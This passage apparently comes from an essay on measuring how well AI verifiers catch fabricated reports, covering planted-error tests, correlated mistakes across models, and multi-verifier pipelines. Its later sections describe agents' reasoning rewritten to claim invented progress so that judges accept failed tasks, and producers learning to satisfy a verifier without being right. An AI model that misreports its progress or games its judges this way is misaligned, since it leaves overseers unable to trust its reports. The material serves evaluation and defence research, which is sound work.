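Two annotators labelled 48 of the claims separately. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The annotators' kappa was 0.89. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, for example, this means they agreed on about 93% of claims. They were not fully isolated, though, since one sat in silently while the other worked.

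A verifier, like Sun and colleagues' system, also needs a separate verdict for claims it could not check. The program in *Beyond fabrication* certified only 23% of claims, and people judged most of the rest traceable. Counting the uncertified claims as false would have rejected more good numbers than bad ones, and counting them as true would have hidden how little the program had checked.

### Planted errors and clean copies

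Researchers plant errors in sound documents because nobody has a list of the fabricated reports that went undetected. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They made one clean copy of each paper and three altered ones with up to four errors each. The errors ranged from a slightly misquoted figure to a reversed conclusion from a cited work.

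Unless a test includes clean copies, without planted errors, a reviewer that objects to everything gets a perfect score. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of them in 512 comments at its high reasoning setting, and 66 in 704 comments without reasoning. The study did not measure false alarms, so the number of wrong comments is unknown.

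A published paper can contain errors of its own, so someone also has to judge whether each objection to a clean copy is correct. Zubeldia and colleagues mostly used panels of models from different companies for this, but for mathematics they used a module of Skepthical, the reviewing system they had built and were testing. If that module misreads an equation, it can raise a false objection and then confirm it.

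### One verifier and then two

Suppose a producer submits 1,000 reports, of which 200 are fabricated. Verifier A catches 85% of the fabricated reports and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones. It accepts 30 fabricated reports and 760 honest ones, so 3.8% of the accepted reports are fabricated. In general, if π is the share of submitted reports that are fabricated, *m* the share of those that the verifier misses, and *f* the share of honest reports that it rejects, then

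fabricated share of accepted reports = π*m* / (π*m* + (1 − π)(1 − *f*)).

The result depends heavily on π. If only 20 of the 1,000 reports were fabricated, A would accept 934 reports, of which 3 (0.3%) would be fabricated, but 49 of the 66 reports it rejected would be honest. A benchmark in which half the cases are fabricated can understate this problem, because honest reports would make up a much smaller share of the same verifier's rejections.

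Now let verifier B, which has the same error rates as A, check everything that A accepted:

| Arrangement | Fabricated, accepted | Honest, accepted | Fabricated share of accepted | Honest, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 200 | 800 | 20% | 0 |
| A alone | 30 | 760 | 3.8% | 40 |
| A, then B with independent errors | 4.5 | 722 | 0.6% | 78 |
| A, then B, which catches only 40% of what A missed | 18 | 722 | 2.4% | 78 |

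In both of the last two rows, B's false rejections are independent of A's, and B reads 790 reports and rejects 38 honest ones. But B removes 25.5 fabricated reports if the fabrications it misses are independent of those A misses, and only 12 if they are not.

A second verifier's cost is best measured per extra error it catches. In Litvak's test, the commercial tool Refine.ink cost $8.77 per error caught and GPT-5.5 cost about four cents. But Refine.ink also caught the most errors that no other system found, so its average cost isn't enough to decide whether it is worth adding.

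B's 40% catch rate is hard to measure precisely because it applies only to the fabrications A misses. In a test with 200 planted fabrications, A misses 30. If B catches 12 of those, the 95% interval for its rate runs from about 23% to 59%. Narrowing the interval to ten points either side of 40% would take about 92 misses by A, and so more than 600 planted fabrications.

### Why verifiers miss the same reports

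In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that human programmers working separately produce programs that fail independently. People at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million tests. The individual versions were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

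Nobody has to copy anyone for this to happen. Suppose that 150 of the 200 fabricated reports are so crude that every verifier catches them, and that each verifier misses any of the 50 subtle ones with probability 60%. A misses 30 reports, B misses 18 of those 30, and both verifiers still catch 85% overall. These are the figures in the last row of the table. If θ is the chance that a verifier misses a particular report, then for two equally good verifiers that find the same reports difficult,

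P(both miss) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Here that is 0.0225 + 0.0675 = 0.09, or 18 reports out of 200. The variance is zero only if every report is equally hard. A verifier that tends to fail on different reports than A does can do better than B, for example by rerunning the code if A read the prose.

Language models show the same pattern. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency:

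*k* = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

"Observed" is the share of cases on which two models are both right or both wrong, and "expected" is the share their accuracies would produce by chance. If A and B both read all 200 fabricated reports, they are both right or both wrong on 88% of them, compared with an expected 74.5%, so *k* is 0.53. Independent verifiers would have a *k* of 0. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to use the models' probabilities and count two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

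They then compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from a smaller model in its family as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate. The models are now old and the similarity measure used only multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect may have changed.

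### Whether mixing models helps

Litvak's results are the strongest evidence for mixing different models. The best single system caught 71 of the 100 errors, but the general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding two commercial tools raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

Pooling also raises the false alarm rate, which Litvak did not measure. If eight verifiers each independently reject 5% of honest reports, 34% of honest reports will get at least one rejection (1 − 0.95⁸). Requiring two objections to reject a report would lower this rate, but it would also miss any error that only one model can find.

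A larger study had less encouraging results. Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). Together, the eight reviews omitted 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. The panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers did. The task may explain some of the difference from Litvak's result, since human reviewers also raise matters of taste, and the main measure gave no credit for weaknesses that only the models found.

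AI reviewers can give the same papers very different ratings, but that isn't evidence that their errors about fabrication are independent. Two reviewers can disagree about a paper's merits and still both overlook an invented number. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated 150 papers, and the rank correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. One reviewer's average rating was 8.43 and another's was 3.95.

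The choice of model can also outweigh the benefit of variety. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models the same one-sentence prompt and found that GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors planted in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Replacing a strong verifier with a weak one for variety could easily make the system worse.

### Nine adjudicators and one rejected paper

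In one case from Wei and colleagues' study, nine AI adjudicators read AI-written reviews of a paper that a conference had rejected, and all nine recommended accepting it. When they read the original human reviews instead, most of them recommended rejecting it.

This case shows that nine votes can rest on one shared input and so carry little more information than one vote. It doesn't show how often that happens, or that the nine were wrong, since the conference's decision is a poor substitute for the truth. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, in 2014 and again in 2021, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct.

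The study's overall figures are more informative. All nine adjudicators disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human ones. But the conference had based its decisions on the same human reviews, which explains some of the closer agreement. A fairer test would give the adjudicators human reviews from a second committee, or use papers with known errors.

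Newsroom America also reports that when the reviewing models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to human ratings. A system with several verifiers should therefore record each verdict before any verifier sees another's.

Agreement can even make a weak pair of verifiers look strong. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves that reviewers' nominations alone can't reveal how accurate they are unless their errors are independent. If errors are independent, their overlap gives an estimate of what both missed:

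missed by both ≈ (caught only by A × caught only by B) / caught by both.

Suppose verifiers A and B both read all 200 fabricated reports. If their errors are independent, both catch 144.5 of the reports, each catches another 25.5 alone, and the formula correctly gives 4.5 missed by both. In the correlated case they agree more often, with 158 caught by both and only 12 by each alone. The formula then gives about 1 missed by both, when the true number is 18, four times as many as in the independent case.

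If errors are positively correlated, the formula gives only a lower bound. People can address this directly by examining a random sample of the accepted reports in full. A sample of 200 from the 740 accepted reports in the last row of the earlier table would contain about five fabricated ones. If people find none in a sample, the bound for clean replays also applies.

### Comparisons that isolate a cause

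Low error rates don't show that separation produced them. For that, two versions of the system have to differ in one respect:

| Question | Compare | Keep equal |
|---|---|---|
| Does separation do more than extra effort? | One agent that writes, checks and revises, with separate agents | Total computation, tools, instructions and retries |
| Does enforcement matter? | A verifier told not to open a document, with one that can't | Roles, model and everything else in the prompt |
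| Does hiding information help? | A verifier that sees the producer's account, with one that doesn't | The reports, the model and its other evidence |
| Does a different model help? | A fresh session of the producer's model, with another model | Computation, and each model's ability |

Waites's study of the writing system lacked the single-agent comparison, and extra effort could explain Sion and April's result on 46 planted faults. The last comparison needs a crossed design, in which each model verifies both models' work, as suggested earlier for Sion and April's experiment.

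The simpler version also needs the same information. *Hyperagents*, an earlier study, found that agents that modify their own software outperformed a fixed comparison agent. According to Newsroom America, Anja Surina and colleagues reproduced this advantage, then shrank it substantially by telling the comparison agent where the evaluation records were.

Zubeldia and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of enforcement, although they enforced a requirement to check, not a limit on access. They gave Skepthical's instructions to Claude Code, which could choose which checks to run, whereas Skepthical always retrieves the cited papers. Skepthical caught 46.7% of the citation errors in the astrophysics papers, and Claude Code caught 26.7%. But Skepthical also used models from three companies, and Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match the two systems' capacity.

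The advantage disappeared on the machine-learning papers, with Skepthical at 53.3% and Claude Code slightly ahead. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that this happened because the models already knew that literature. The use of different models to plant the errors could also have contributed, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 planted those in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro planted those in the machine-learning papers.

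Fixed reports are the right choice for comparing verifiers, but to measure the whole system, the producer has to write new reports under each arrangement, because the arrangement may change what it writes. In Jeffries's test with fixed answers, any change in the verdict had to come from the wording of the tool's output. Jeffries warns against a causal reading of the rates for overclaims that agents wrote themselves, because each wording had led to different answers.

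### Judges that believe the producer's account

An experiment on hiding information needs cases in which the information could mislead. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) created them by rewriting the agent's stated reasoning in 800 recorded attempts at web tasks, while leaving its actions and the screenshots unchanged. In one task, the agent had to book from March 30 but clicked March 31. In the rewritten reasoning, the agent claimed that the system had confirmed the correct date, and the judge changed its verdict from failure to success.

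Rewriting the agent's reasoning to include invented progress made GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V accept failed attempts 20 to 30 percentage points more often. A confident style alone raised false acceptance by 5 to 10 points. Warning the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced GPT-4o's increase from 27 points to 18, but measures of this kind often increased judges' rejection of successful attempts too. A judge's ordinary accuracy poorly predicted how easily the rewriting fooled it, so a test without misleading accounts would not identify the most vulnerable judges.

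A producer can mislead a judge without intending to. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that adding an ordinary justification to wrong answers reduced 14 judges' rejection rate for those answers by about 13 percentage points, and that deliberate persuasion had no larger effect. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" after seeing a plausible explanation, but only 10% after seeing an empty explanation in the same format, so most of the effect came from the content.

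Verifiers with access to the evidence can still be misled. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that could inspect the agent's environment. A false statement that a fault was present still swayed them, especially when it was attributed to an expert. A request to check for the fault swayed them much less. On four of the five datasets, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did. A test should therefore include honest reports with false accusations attached, particularly if one verifier reads another's findings, as Waites's Critic apparently could.

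These results seem to conflict with Li's finding, in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, that hiding a coding agent's final message made no measurable difference. An ordinary final message may contain less false detail than reasoning rewritten to mislead. Developers can test whether hiding messages matters in a particular workflow by comparing results with its own producer's messages shown and hidden.

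### When planted cases differ from natural ones

Suppose verifier A catches 95% of invented numbers and 45% of real numbers taken from the wrong experiment. If 80% of the planted cases are invented numbers, A catches

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 45% = 85%.

If natural fabrications have the opposite mix, which is roughly what *Beyond fabrication* found, A catches only 55% of them. It then accepts 90 of the 200 fabricated reports instead of 30, and 10.6% of the accepted reports are fabricated instead of 3.8%, even though the verifier is the same.

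Planted errors are often too easy to catch. The models caught nearly all of Litvak's first set, so Litvak made harder ones by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. Selective reporting also omits information, so a benchmark made only of inserted falsehoods would overstate how well a verifier protects against it.

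Reporting results separately for each type and severity of error lets readers weight them by the mix they expect. Litvak considers estimating the natural mix from detection rates. If a system catches 10% of one type of error, the true number is about ten times the number found. Litvak points out that this fails for a type that no system catches, because the number found is zero and so is any multiple of it. A random sample of real reports, checked by people against the full record, would give a better estimate but is slow to collect.

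### Producers that adapt to the verifier

Error rates also become outdated when the producer learns from the verifier's decisions. In the earlier example, A caught every crude fabrication and missed 60% of the subtle ones. If training or repeated revision removes only what A rejects, the crude ones will disappear first. If the producer then made 200 fabrications, all of them subtle, A would accept 120, and 13.6% of the accepted reports would be fabricated, even though A's ability to detect either kind had not changed.

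The producer can also learn the verifier's mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that failed an agent for overlooking a punctuation fragment, although the agent had found the main violation in a contract. Revising an agent to satisfy that judge would teach it to report punctuation fragments. Presentation can also influence the verifier. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that having a model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers.

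*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) shows how to measure reward hacking during training. The researchers trained a model against a weaker, fixed judge and tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. A fall in that correlation meant the model was learning to win approval without being right. The correct answers did not affect the reward.

One defence is to hide the criteria from the producer. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) hid the judge's scoring guide from the model and let the judge rerun the model's code. Hidden criteria are harder to target, but every score still reveals something about them. A designer can keep a second verifier whose verdicts never reach the producer, and test both verifiers regularly on newly planted cases. If the producer's pass rate rises with the verifier used in training but not with the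 hidden one, the producer has probably learned to satisfy the training verifier without improving its reports.
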